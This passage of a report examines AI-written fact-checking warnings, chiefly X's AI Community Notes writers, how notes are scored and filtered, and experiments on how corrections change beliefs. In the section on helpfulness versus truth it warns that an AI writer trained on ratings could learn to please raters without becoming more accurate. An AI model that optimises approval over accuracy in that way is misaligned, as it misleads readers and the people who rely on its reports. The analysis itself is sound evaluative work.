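An expert who rates a finished warning may still lack the information needed to approve it for publication. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents about the AI tools they used and what those tools should explain. Nine stressed that others should be able to repeat a check. They wanted to know which search terms a tool used, which sources it looked at and why it chose some over others. One Polish fact-checker avoided paid tools so that readers could follow the same steps.

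They also wanted primary sources, such as official records, datasets and original photographs, because news articles add interpretation. MUSE ranks sources by publisher and doesn't favor primary ones, so an article from a reputable newspaper can rank high even if the newspaper copied a caption.

Evidence should be specific enough to check quickly. A fact-checker who worked with suspected deepfakes wanted to know the exact moment in a video when the lips move wrongly, partly so they could show it to readers. For a photograph, the equivalent would be a close-up of the shop sign or number plate that shows where it was taken.

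Eight of the ten discussed how tools should explain uncertainty. Several found percentages useless, and one asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said a bare score would make him "more sceptical, not less". He wanted a reason for the doubt, such as the key report coming from a scientist with a history of retractions.

The interviewees disagreed about whether an explanation has to reflect how the tool really works. Some would accept a simplified account that readers could understand, while one worried that a model might invent its methodology. Having ordinary software log each search and page as the system works would avoid part of this problem, because the model could not make up those steps afterwards.

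The ten people interviewed in mid-2024 distinguished between what they needed and what they would give their readers. A system can serve both groups by attaching the log to a short warning. For the Eastbrook photograph, readers would get the 50-word note. The editor would also see that the system had rejected page C because the page was about another Eastbrook, and that the system had found no photograph of the street taken today.

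### How many warnings would be right

All these tests evaluate existing warnings, but a platform also needs to know how many of its warnings will be wrong. False alarms can outnumber correct warnings if most posts are not misleading, as with Delvecchio and colleagues' system.

Suppose again that 100 of every 1,000 posts are misleading, and that a system correctly classifies 87% of the misleading posts and 87% of the rest. It issues 87 correct warnings and 117 false ones (13% of the 900 posts that are not misleading), so 43% of its warnings are correct.

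If half the posts were misleading, as in most test sets, 87% of the same system's warnings would be correct. If only 10 in 1,000 were misleading, about 6% of its warnings would be correct. A platform can therefore raise this percentage without changing the system by running it only on posts that users have reported, as long as reported posts are more often misleading than others.

The platform can also raise the threshold so that the system issues a warning only when a post's score is very high. The table shows how this would affect the 1,000 posts, of which 100 are misleading. It assumes that the scores of honest and misleading posts follow two bell curves of the same width, so a real system might do better or worse.

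| Honest posts flagged | Correct warnings | False warnings | Misleading posts missed | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 87 | 117 | 13 | 43% |
| 5% | 73 | 45 | 27 | 62% |
| 1% | 47 | 9 | 53 | 84% |

With the strictest setting, false warnings fall from 117 to 9, but the system misses more than half of the misleading posts. The best setting depends on whether an editor reviews the warnings before they are published. If so, the first setting may be acceptable, because the editor can discard the false warnings and will see most of the misleading posts. If the warnings go straight to the public, 117 false warnings per 1,000 posts would be hard to defend, especially when some of those posts are genuine photographs of an emergency.

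These figures measure only whether the verdict was correct, and some correct verdicts will come with a wrong explanation. If 70% of the 87 correct warnings had a fully correct explanation, a share similar to MUSE's, about 61 of the original 204 warnings (30%) would have both the verdict and the explanation right.

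## AI-written notes on X: how they are produced and how readers rate them

X runs the largest documented system for showing AI-written warnings to the public. Only people could write Community Notes until 2 September 2025, when X opened an interface that lets AI programs propose them. Volunteers rate these notes the same way as human-written ones, and the rating form labels the notes that come from an AI.

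*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's own AI program, Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed over four weeks in June 2026, while using 22% of the volunteers' ratings. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are evaluating a system they run.

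### How ratings decide which notes appear

A volunteer can rate a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). With a simple average, the larger political camp could decide which notes appear, so X looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Its public algorithm predicts each rating from four parts:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, i_u is the leniency of one rater, and i_n is the note's helpfulness after accounting for leniency and viewpoint. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoint, which in practice runs roughly from left (negative) to right (positive). Their product is high when the rater and the note lean the same way.

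The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings on the platform. X labels a note helpful and displays it if i_n is at least 0.40 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) lists some further conditions, such as a minimum surplus of helpful ratings.

A helpful rating counts for less when it comes from a rater whose viewpoint already favours the note. Suppose μ is 0.2 and a rater with a leniency of 0.1 calls a note helpful (a rating of 1). If the rater's viewpoint is 0.5 and the note's is 0.2, their shared viewpoint explains 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the rating, which leaves 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6 to credit to the note. If the rater's viewpoint is 0.8 and the note's is 0.45, shared viewpoint explains 0.36 and leaves only 0.34.

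The number of ratings matters too. The algorithm penalises high values of i_n, which has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings worth zero. For a note with k ratings, the score is:

i_n = average amount left over × k / (k + 8.97)

| Ratings | Score if each rating leaves 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 |
| 18 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.55 |

The note needs 18 such ratings to appear, but one more "helpful" rating could remove it. If that rating comes from the natural supporter and leaves only 0.34, the score drops from just above 0.400 to 0.398.

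The penalty protects readers from notes that a few friends have voted up, but it also holds back many good ones. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that met every main condition except the score. A third of them had a high enough average rating but too few ratings. Many will never get enough, since 44% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from established raters after the first day. X displays about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post.

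### Choosing posts and drafting notes

The Community Writer starts from lists of posts that X supplies to all AI writers. A post gets onto a list when users ask for a note or show doubt in some other way, for example by asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. The shortest list has about 430 posts a day, all with several requests. The longest has about 24,000 a day and includes posts with only a single sign of doubt. The median post is about three hours old when it reaches the longest list and about ten hours old when it reaches the shortest.

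A small model then predicts which posts are likely to get a displayed note, from data such as views, replies, the author's history and the text. A note needs about ten ratings to get helpful status, so writing one for a post that hardly anyone will see wastes effort. The longest list includes 73% of the posts on which a human-written note got helpful status, but only 56% remain after filtering.

Two versions of Grok write the drafts. One is the standard Grok 4.20 with detailed instructions. The other is CN Grok, which SpaceXAI trained on Community Notes data. Its prompt is shorter and includes sources that users suggested when they asked for a note. Both versions can search the web and X, open pages, and look at pictures and video. Both can decline to write a note if the post needs no correction or the sources are too weak. Each model writes up to three drafts, and a separate model picks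 the one that best addresses the post's claim without giving an opinion.

Several filters, which Miller and colleagues call rejectors, then examine the chosen draft. One is a version of Grok trained to predict whether volunteers will find the note helpful. Another compares the draft with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed, and rejects it if it repeats a specific mistake. A third checks the sources against the post's pictures.

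For the longest list, these were the results for June:

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| On the list | 682,889 |
| Kept by the first filter | 116,649 |
| Draft written | 76,787 |
| Note submitted | 8,981 |
| Note reached helpful status | 946 |

The filters rejected 88% of the drafts, and volunteers gave helpful status to about a tenth of the rest.

After submission, the program checks the ratings every minute. It can delete a note after three or four ratings if it is very confident that the note will fail, and it requires less confidence from the fifth rating onwards. The inputs to the model that makes this decision include the number of helpful and unhelpful ratings from the left, the centre and the right. The program may also try a revised note after one hour and again after three.

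Deletion saves volunteers from rating notes that have no real chance of approval. But most of these steps predict whether raters will approve of a note, and an accurate note can be unpopular. If one political side dislikes a true correction, the program may withdraw it before most raters see it.

### The screenshot check

The picture check is the most relevant one for out-of-context images. A program takes a high-resolution screenshot of the post, or captures several moments if it is a video, and takes full-page screenshots of every source the draft cites. A model then compares them. If the note says that a picture is out of context, the instructions require a cited source to contain exactly the same picture, so an article about the right event with a different photograph isn't enough.

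This rule would have caught some of the worst warnings from older systems. For example, Delvecchio and colleagues' warning about the Second World War cited pages that probably didn't contain the submitted photograph. For the Eastbrook flood photograph, a note citing page A (the newspaper page from 2014) would pass, and a note citing page C (about another Eastbrook) would fail.

A draft that fails the first comparison gets three more and has to pass all of them. Suppose the model wrongly fails a good note one time in ten, and its errors are independent. The extra comparisons raise the note's overall chance of passing from 90% to 97%. A bad note with a one-in-ten chance of passing each comparison gains less than a tenth of a percentage point. In practice the errors are probably not independent, since the model may misread the same picture the same way each time, so the benefit will be smaller.

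An exact match still doesn't prove where a picture came from, and the check is little help with AI-generated images, which have no original to find. Some correct notes will also fail the check because the only page with the original photograph is behind a login wall. Miller and colleagues publish accuracy figures for the models that choose posts and delete notes, but not for this check. They have released the prompt, so other researchers could measure how often the check is wrong.

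### What the June figures measure

The Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes, so its notes are displayed more often than average. They use few ratings partly because some are deleted early and stop collecting votes. Miller and colleagues calculate that a rating on one of its notes has a 29% chance of going to a note that reaches helpful status, compared with 17% for notes by the best human writers. These percentages measure how well the system uses volunteers' time rather than the quality of its notes.

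The Community Writer is also fast. When another writer proposed a note on the same post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time, not counting notes it deleted. Early notes get more views, and the program's notes received 55% of all views of displayed notes.

Human writers still cover posts that the AI writers miss. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI-written proposals and 30% had only human-written ones. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. That may be true of some posts, but others might not have received a human note even without the AI one.

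### A field test by outside researchers

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides the best independent evidence on how readers rate AI notes. Li and Bakker built an AI writer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and, if so, wrote one in under 280 characters. They instructed the model to prefer no note if it was unsure. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, which the researchers compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

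AI notes received a higher share of helpful ratings from every political group:

| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Centre | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Li and Bakker then modelled each rating on the scale from 0 to 1, allowing some raters to be more generous than others and some notes to be better than others. If f is the rater's viewpoint on X's scale, their estimates give:

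advantage of AI notes = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

For a rater at the exact centre (f = 0), the AI advantage is 0.104, with an expected rating of 0.785 for a human note and 0.889 for an AI note. The advantage is still 0.100 at f = −0.5, on the left, but only 0.013 at f = 0.5, on the right. Beyond about 0.55, the formula predicts higher ratings for human notes. The paper describes the AI advantage as holding across the political spectrum, which is true of the three group averages but not of strongly right-leaning raters.

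The estimated advantage of AI notes also depends on the comparison. When the statistical model allowed for differences between posts instead of between notes, the central estimate fell to 0.066 but stayed clearly above zero. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the remaining comparisons.

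X's scoring formula penalises notes with few ratings, so the researchers also compared AI and human notes at equal exposure. For each post, they kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on it. They then reran X's algorithm on the remaining 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. AI notes scored 0.21 on average and human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. Both averages are far below the 0.40 needed for display, partly because this method discards most of the ratings. Only 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human notes would have appeared, and that difference could be due to chance.

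The AI writer's advantage over people was largest on text-only posts, smaller on posts with images or videos, and minimal or indistinguishable from zero on posts about AI-generated content. The model could look at the pictures, but it couldn't run reverse image searches or read SynthID watermarks. Li and Bakker expect that adding such tools would help. They excluded "media notes", which X attaches to a picture or video wherever it appears, so the study provides little evidence about the notes most directly concerned with images.

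Raters could see which notes came from an AI, so their votes may reflect their opinions of AI as well as of the text. By contrast, the ratings that Zhou and colleagues collected for MUSE were blind.

### Why the success rates seem to conflict

Despite the better ratings, only 13.1% of Li and Bakker's AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of the human notes on the same posts. AI notes did better than human ones in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Among the roughly 424,000 notes it covers, from September 2025 to March 2026, 18.0% of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of the human notes.

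| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker, all notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker, notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Li and Bakker, notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| R Street Institute, all notes on X | 18.0% | 8.9% |

Timing explains most of the gap that Li and Bakker found. An AI writer receives a post only after enough users have asked for a note, while people can write one at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes collected 110 ratings on average and AI notes 60, and the scoring formula favours notes with more ratings. The gap nearly disappears when both notes have at least 30 ratings or were written at about the same time.

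The gap that R Street Institute found probably has more to do with which posts human and AI writers write about. Human notes on the posts that Li and Bakker studied succeeded 18.0% of the time, twice the rate for human notes in general. Posts on which users have requested notes therefore seem much easier to annotate successfully, and AI writers work only on those. People also write about cryptocurrency spam and posts that few others will see, and 18% of their notes say that a post is not misleading, which AI writers cannot do.

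The two studies are compatible if AI notes are slightly better than human notes on the same post but often arrive later. The doubled success rate reported by R Street Institute doesn't show that AI notes are twice as good. Neither result is specific to images, and the studies covered different AI writers.

R Street Institute also compares only the notes that got a final decision. AI again did better, with 88.8% of its notes rated helpful, against 68.5% of the human ones. This comparison excludes notes that are waiting for ratings, but it doesn't account for any difference in how difficult the posts were.

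Raters' main complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. They gave this reason in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke. Raters were less likely to describe AI notes than human notes as argumentative or speculative.

AI writers also said that a post contained manipulated media in 39.4% of their notes, compared with 13.3% for human writers. These figures measure only how often writers chose that category, not how often they were right. R Street Institute suggests that AI has a natural advantage in detecting altered pictures, but Li and Bakker's weak result on AI-generated content is a reason to doubt this.

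### Notes that people help an AI to revise

X has also tried having people and AI write notes together. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted "collaborative notes" in response to requests from experienced contributors. Other contributors rate each draft and suggest changes, and Grok may then write a new version. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed all 19,146 versions written for 10,600 posts by early May.

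Only 1.8% of these notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. X treats each revision as a new note, and each post had nearly two versions of its note on average, so counting posts instead of versions could raise the rate to about 3% at most.

A shortage of ratings is one likely cause. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, which is too few for helpful status. Ratings don't carry over between versions, and only 41% of the people who rated the first version returned to rate the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some ratings forward. The posts may also be harder, since 76.5% had no other proposed note.

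People's suggestions seemed to improve the text. The last version scored higher on average than the first, and the improvement was greatest after Grok incorporated suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim, questioned whether a note was needed or corrected the wording. Grok used suggestions about sources most often, in 38% of cases, and objections to AI itself only 4% of the time. Part of the measured gain may be due to chance, because drafts with poor scores are the most likely to be revised, and some of those scores would have risen on a second rating even without changes.

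### Helpful is not the same as true

A note gets Helpful status when people with different viewpoints rate it helpful, whether or not any of them opened its source. Requiring agreement across political lines probably filters out many one-sided notes, but both sides can accept the same mistake.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the examined notes on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, while Zhou and colleagues' experts found factual faults in about four in ten highly rated notes. The first study covered a subject with plenty of authoritative sources, and the second counted missing context as a fault. Both evaluated notes written before AI writers joined. Neither the June figures nor Li and Bakker's ratings include an independent check of whether the AI notes were true.

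An AI writer that learns from ratings could get better at pleasing raters without becoming more accurate. SpaceXAI trained CN Grok on what people had found helpful, and most of the Community Writer's filters also select for helpfulness. The screenshot check is an exception because it compares a claim with its evidence. Regular audits by fact-checkers of a random sample of displayed AI notes would show whether accuracy improves along with helpfulness.

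Whether displayed notes reduce reposting, or change what people believe about an image, as a Dutch experiment tested, requires evidence other than ratings.

### False posts that never get a note

True notes often don't appear on X. Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours over several election cycles, built an AI note writer for the 2026 American midterms and approved each note before submitting it. She describes two obstacles in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026).

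The first is finding evidence. Many state and local government sites block automated visitors, and officials often answer rumours on Facebook or X, where people can read the replies but her program can't retrieve them. The program then can't use the information until a journalist publishes it.

Notes also need enough support from raters on both sides to appear. Influential accounts claimed that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, citing vote totals that changed on the Associated Press website during an update. The news agency, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim. Humans and AI programs both wrote notes, but none got enough support to appear.

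NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that 93.1% of the election falsehoods it sampled were unflagged. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) sampled posts that AFP's American bureau had already fact-checked. Notes appeared on 20.5% of those posts on X but only 3.0% of those on Instagram. A published fact check gives a note writer a ready-made source, so lack of evidence can't explain most of the missing notes.

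Meta told Mantzarlis that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under its former American fact-checking programme, and that its system needs time to develop. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, worries that "the claims that matter most, especially the polarizing ones, go unnoted". Both can be right, because a system can produce more notes while covering fewer of the claims fact-checkers consider important.

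More AI notes won't solve this without more raters or a different rule. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger than those behind several notes that X has already displayed. He tested this rule on about 857,000 past notes and found that it would have added nearly 36,000. Raters judged these about as favourably as the notes that only X's rule displayed. The proposed rule would help notes that have too few ratings, but a note that one side rejects would still need support from that side.

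### Who writes the notes

Columbia Journalism Review reported that, by one count, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of visible notes each day. Indicator, a publication about online deception, later found that eight accounts were writing half of them, and attributed this to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

Most of those notes came from X itself. DiResta (2026), writing in *Briefing* with two Indicator journalists, reports that six accounts running the Community Writer produced more than 90% of AI notes in September 2026 and 55% of all notes with helpful status. X created the notes programme to move decisions about misinformation from the company to users. DiResta and her co-authors argue that X has now taken back much of that power.

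They also doubt that X's accounts lead because of better notes. Counting deleted notes, about 9% of the accounts' notes reach helpful status, a rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific human writers. X does have more resources. It can use Grok and search X for free, while outsiders have to pay. In June its accounts drafted about 240,000 notes to get roughly 3,600 displayed, a volume an unpaid developer could hardly afford.

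X says that raters decide which notes appear, whoever writes them. Miller and colleagues add that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as other AI writers and earns its daily quota in the same way, and that anyone is free to copy it. Outsiders could still find it hard to build an equivalent, because CN Grok's skill comes from further training on Community Notes data and, according to the paper, X forbids using its content to train or fine-tune a foundation model.

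The two sides are describing different powers, one held by volunteers and the other by X. Volunteers can block any note from X's program, and in June they declined to give helpful status to about nine in ten. But they can only choose among the notes they are shown, while X decides which posts its program writes about, which sources it prefers and when it withdraws a note. Volunteers could miss a consistent bias in those choices, because they can't rate a note that was never drafted. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the program's code, so outsiders can look for such a bias, though they would have to search for missing notes as well as bad ones.

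## What warnings and corrections do to beliefs

Most experiments on whether warnings and corrections change beliefs have tested texts that people wrote about false headlines and posts. Fewer have tested warnings on pictures or warnings written by AI, so the general results are only a first estimate of how a VLM's note on a photograph would affect beliefs.

### How to test a warning

To test whether the note on the made-up Eastbrook flood photograph works, a researcher can have a computer randomly assign each participant to see the post with or without the note. Everyone then answers the same question, such as how accurate the claim is that the street flooded this morning. With enough participants, the two groups will be similar in age, politics and everything else, so any clear difference in their answers comes from the note. Comparing people who happened to read the note with people who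 didn't would be misleading, because the readers may have been more sceptical to begin with.

Participants should also rate true posts, since a note that made people distrust everything would look like a success in a test with only false ones. Some of the false posts should have no warning, as on a real platform. The researcher should ask participants to rate the posts again days or weeks later, without showing the note a second time.

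*The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) follows most of this design. The researchers showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, three true and six false. One group saw only the posts. The other two groups also saw a comment from another user disputing four of the false posts, with a link to a fact check in one group and no link in the other. The remaining two false posts had no correction, so the researchers could check whether correcting some falsehoods made others more believable. They didn't question participants again later.

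Even a careful survey differs from ordinary scrolling. Asking people how accurate a post is makes them think about accuracy, which they might not otherwise do. They may also share different posts from the ones they say they would.

### Calculating discernment

Discernment is average belief in true items minus average belief in false ones. Here is an invented example on a scale from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate):

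| Average belief | Without warnings | With warnings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False items | 2.4 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| True items | 3.0 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Discernment | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.4 |

The warnings made people slightly more doubtful of true items but much more doubtful of false ones, so discernment rose. If belief in true items had fallen to 2.4, discernment would have stayed at 0.6, and people would have believed both kinds of item less without getting better at telling them apart.

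Percentage reductions are hard to compare between studies that use different scales, because they depend on how the answers are numbered. The fall from 2.4 to 1.8 is a reduction of 25%. If the researcher had numbered the same four answers from 0 to 3 instead of 1 to 4, the fall would be from 1.4 to 0.8, a reduction of 43%.

People are fairly good at telling true news from false without help. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a talk on their meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others), reports 303 estimates from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. In 298 of those estimates, people rated true news as more accurate than false news. The published version, *Spotting False News and Doubting True News* (2025), adds that people doubt true news more than they believe false news, so there is more room to improve discernment by raising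 belief in true news than by lowering belief in false news.

### How much warnings lower belief

*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) reports the largest set of experiments on labels, 21 experiments with a total of 14,133 Americans. Participants saw between 12 and 36 headlines, and about half, chosen at random, also saw warning labels on most of the false ones. In ten experiments, participants said how accurate the headlines were, and in the other eleven, they said how likely they were to share them. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%.

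The effect was smaller but still present among people who distrust fact-checkers. Among the most distrustful, belief fell by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. Reynolds (2024), in *Fact checks work*, puts the drop in belief at about 20% among the least trusting quarter of participants.

MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) lists several possible reasons why labels work even on people who distrust their source. Someone can think fact-checkers choose their targets unfairly and still accept that a particular headline is false. A label may also prompt people to look harder at the headline and find its faults themselves. Or people may worry that sharing something with a public warning on it would hurt their reputation, which would fit the finding that labels reduced sharing more than belief among the most distrustful.

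The user comments that Altay and colleagues tested had much smaller effects. The table shows how far they lowered belief in false posts and willingness to share them, on a four-point scale:

| Country | Belief, no link | Belief, with link | Sharing, no link | Sharing, with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Brazil | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| India | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

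Only the two effects of comments with a link in India were statistically significant. The differences between countries were not.

One reason for the small effects is that few participants believed the posts in the first place. The reported figures imply an average belief of about 0.85 in the United Kingdom, on a scale from 0 to 3, so even a perfect correction couldn't have lowered it by more than that. The survey was in March 2021, a year into the pandemic, when many people had probably made up their minds about such claims. The comments were also short and came from unknown users, whereas the American labels came from professional fact-checkers. Because the two studies differed in so many ways, nobody can tell how much each difference mattered.

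A platform's warnings will therefore probably do the most good on claims that many readers find plausible but haven't made up their minds about. An old flood photograph with a believable caption is a better candidate for a warning than a conspiracy theory most people already reject.

### A disputed average

A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín seemed to show that corrections of false claims about science don't work on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this result came from averaging two different things.

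Suppose people who have never seen a false claim rate its accuracy at 2.0, people who have seen it rate it at 3.0, and people who have seen both the claim and a correction rate it at 2.5. The correction effect is 0.5, the amount by which the correction lowered belief. The persistence of the misinformation is also 0.5, because belief is still that much higher than among people who never saw the claim. Chan and Albarracín gave persistence a minus sign and pooled it with the correction effect. In this example the average would be zero, even though the correction removed half of the increase in belief.

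Chan and Albarracin's meta-analysis found an overall effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. In their 2025 reply to a critique, they give the effect of corrections alone as 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). If answers on a four-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.9, that is a fall of about 0.35 points.

They defend the pooling because they wanted to know whether corrections eliminate a false belief rather than just reduce it, and because only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects. Both sides now agree that corrections lower belief. The 0.39 figure is more useful for deciding whether to show a warning, because it compares people who saw a correction with people who saw only the false claim.

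The true effect may be smaller than 0.39, because Chan and Albarracin found signs that researchers leave experiments with ineffective corrections unpublished. An earlier meta-analysis, which wasn't limited to science, put the effect of corrections between 1.14 and 1.33, so estimates depend heavily on which studies are included.

### Continued influence

Psychologists call the half-point of belief that remained in the example *continued influence*. A false claim tends to keep shaping people's reasoning after they have accepted that it is false. Someone might accept that the Eastbrook photograph dates from 2014 and still feel that the emergency services were slow this morning.

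Asking only whether the caption is accurate could miss this. In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) therefore also asked questions whose answers depended on the false belief. For example, after correcting the myth that alcohol promotes sleep, they asked whether participants would advise a friend with insomnia against two glasses of wine before bed. A similar question about Eastbrook would be whether the town needs outside help today.

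Psychologists have long advised telling people what is true instead of only denying what is false. A denial alone leaves readers without another explanation, so the false one may still be all that comes to mind. For example, readers told only that a photograph is not from this morning still don't know when it was taken, so a correction should add that it shows the flood of February 2014. Seeing the false claim and the facts together may also help people notice the conflict and revise their belief. Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which corrections with factual details worked better than those that only called a claim false.

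Warnings can have some effect on beliefs even without giving reasons. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 36 social media posts, half of them misleading. Some participants saw flags without reasons on the misleading posts, and others saw real Community Notes that explained what was wrong. Flags attributed to experts raised the average rating of how misleading those posts were by 7.1 percentage points, and flags attributed to other users raised it by 6.0. The notes also helped people identify misleading posts.

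Adding detail to a correction doesn't reliably make it much more effective either. Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, found that the style of a correction made little difference, including whether it was simple or detailed. Altay and colleagues' links included a preview of the fact check's headline and the news organisation behind it, but adding the link lowered belief by only another 0.05 points across the three countries, which could be due to chance.

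Remembering more of a correction may not itself lower belief in a rumour. *Combatting rumors around the French election* describes four experiments in which people who remembered more of a fact-checking article were also more likely to reject the rumour. In one of them, the researchers gave some participants a memory test straight after reading. A week later, those participants remembered more of the article than the others did, but believed the rumour just as much. The correlation may arise because people who reject a rumour pay more attention to the article that debunks it.

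Including the true account is therefore easier to justify as a way to help readers understand than as a way to change what they believe. A reader can't learn from the word "false" that a photograph shows a flood in 2014. The true account may also reduce the false claim's continued influence, but a longer note probably won't lower belief much more than a short one.

Whether a correction begins with the facts or the myth makes little difference. Swire-Thompson and colleagues ran four experiments, one of them in an online course on climate change with 1,002 students. The students' average score on a five-point test of climate knowledge rose from 4.31 to 4.56, whether the lectures began with the myth or the facts. In the last experiment, beginning with the myth worked slightly better after a delay. But in the first, people who read the facts first gave more accurate estimates of how many climate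 scientists agree that humans cause global warming. Corrections that gave only the facts also worked.

### What became of the backfire effect

For years, many people worried that corrections could strengthen false beliefs. In an influential 2010 study, Nyhan and Reifler found that some corrections increased misperceptions among people whose politics favoured the false claim. Other researchers suggested that repeating a myth to correct it could also strengthen belief in it, because repetition makes the myth more familiar and people tend to believe what sounds familiar.

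Later experiments mostly found neither kind of backfire. Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026) looked for it around the 2024 Paris Olympics in *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*. They chose claims that might provoke resistance, about transgender athletes, COVID-19 vaccines and security threats. Participants in France, South Africa and the United States rated a set of claims before the Games and saw a fact-check after each. About three weeks later, 606 of them rated the same claims and some new ones.

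People found the old false claims slightly less believable than the new ones, the opposite of what would be expected if the fact-checks had backfired. On a scale from 1 (very accurate) to 6 (very inaccurate), they gave the old claims an average of 3.86 and the new ones 3.79, a tiny difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment found a small side effect. People guessed that 56 in 100 of their fellow citizens would believe a claim they had seen debunked, compared with 54 for a new one. They may have reasoned that nobody would debunk a claim unless many people believed it.

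Warnings and corrections can still backfire for some people and some claims, but this happens too rarely to justify withholding a warning. A more common problem is that people forget the correction.

### How long corrections last

The same Olympic experiment provides little evidence that the fact-checks still worked well after three weeks. If they had, people would have rated the old false claims as clearly less accurate than the new ones. They did so for only two of the six claims, one about a vaccine requirement and one about an energy drink.

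Other experiments differ on how quickly the effect fades. According to *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026), fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the effect had largely disappeared within two weeks. Reminders made it last significantly longer. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found a more durable effect in 197 students, who still believed corrected myths less than uncorrected ones after one or three weeks, although belief was higher at three weeks than at one.

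The setting may explain some of the difference. In a laboratory, the students read explanations of about 65 words, mostly on topics with little political meaning, such as animals, hypnotism and the brain. A person scrolling past a note on an election rumour will probably give it less attention and may soon see the rumour again.

A warning shown with a post can stop someone from sharing it, which is an advantage over a later correction even if the person forgets the warning a week later. But a platform that wants lasting changes in belief should probably show the correction again, especially when the same picture is reposted with a new caption.

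### Doubt that spreads to true information

Warnings can also make people doubt things that are true. In late 2022, researchers ran online experiments with about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Some participants saw Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, while a control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated two false and three true statements on a four-point scale.

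In the United States, most of the posts lowered belief in the false statements, but many also lowered belief in the true ones. The researchers warned that this trade-off could be harmful because most people see far more reliable news than misinformation. The results in Poland were mixed, and in Hong Kong none of the effects was statistically significant.

In the invented discernment example, warnings lowered belief by 0.6 points for each false item and 0.2 points for each true one. If someone sees more than three true items for every false one, the warnings reduce their belief in true items by more in total than their belief in false ones, even though discernment rises. This relies on the uncertain assumptions that the doubt spreads to everything the person reads and that a little doubt about a true item is as harmful as a little belief in a false one.

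Fact-checks of specific claims did better than general warnings about misinformation. In the United States, the two kinds of fact-check lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 and 0.37 points. The kind that emphasised who had made the false claim also lowered belief in true statements by 0.11 points, while the kind that emphasised the claim itself had no significant effect on them. These fact-checks were the only posts that improved discernment in any of the three countries. In Poland, news coverage that warned of misinformation without reporting its prevalence made discernment worse.

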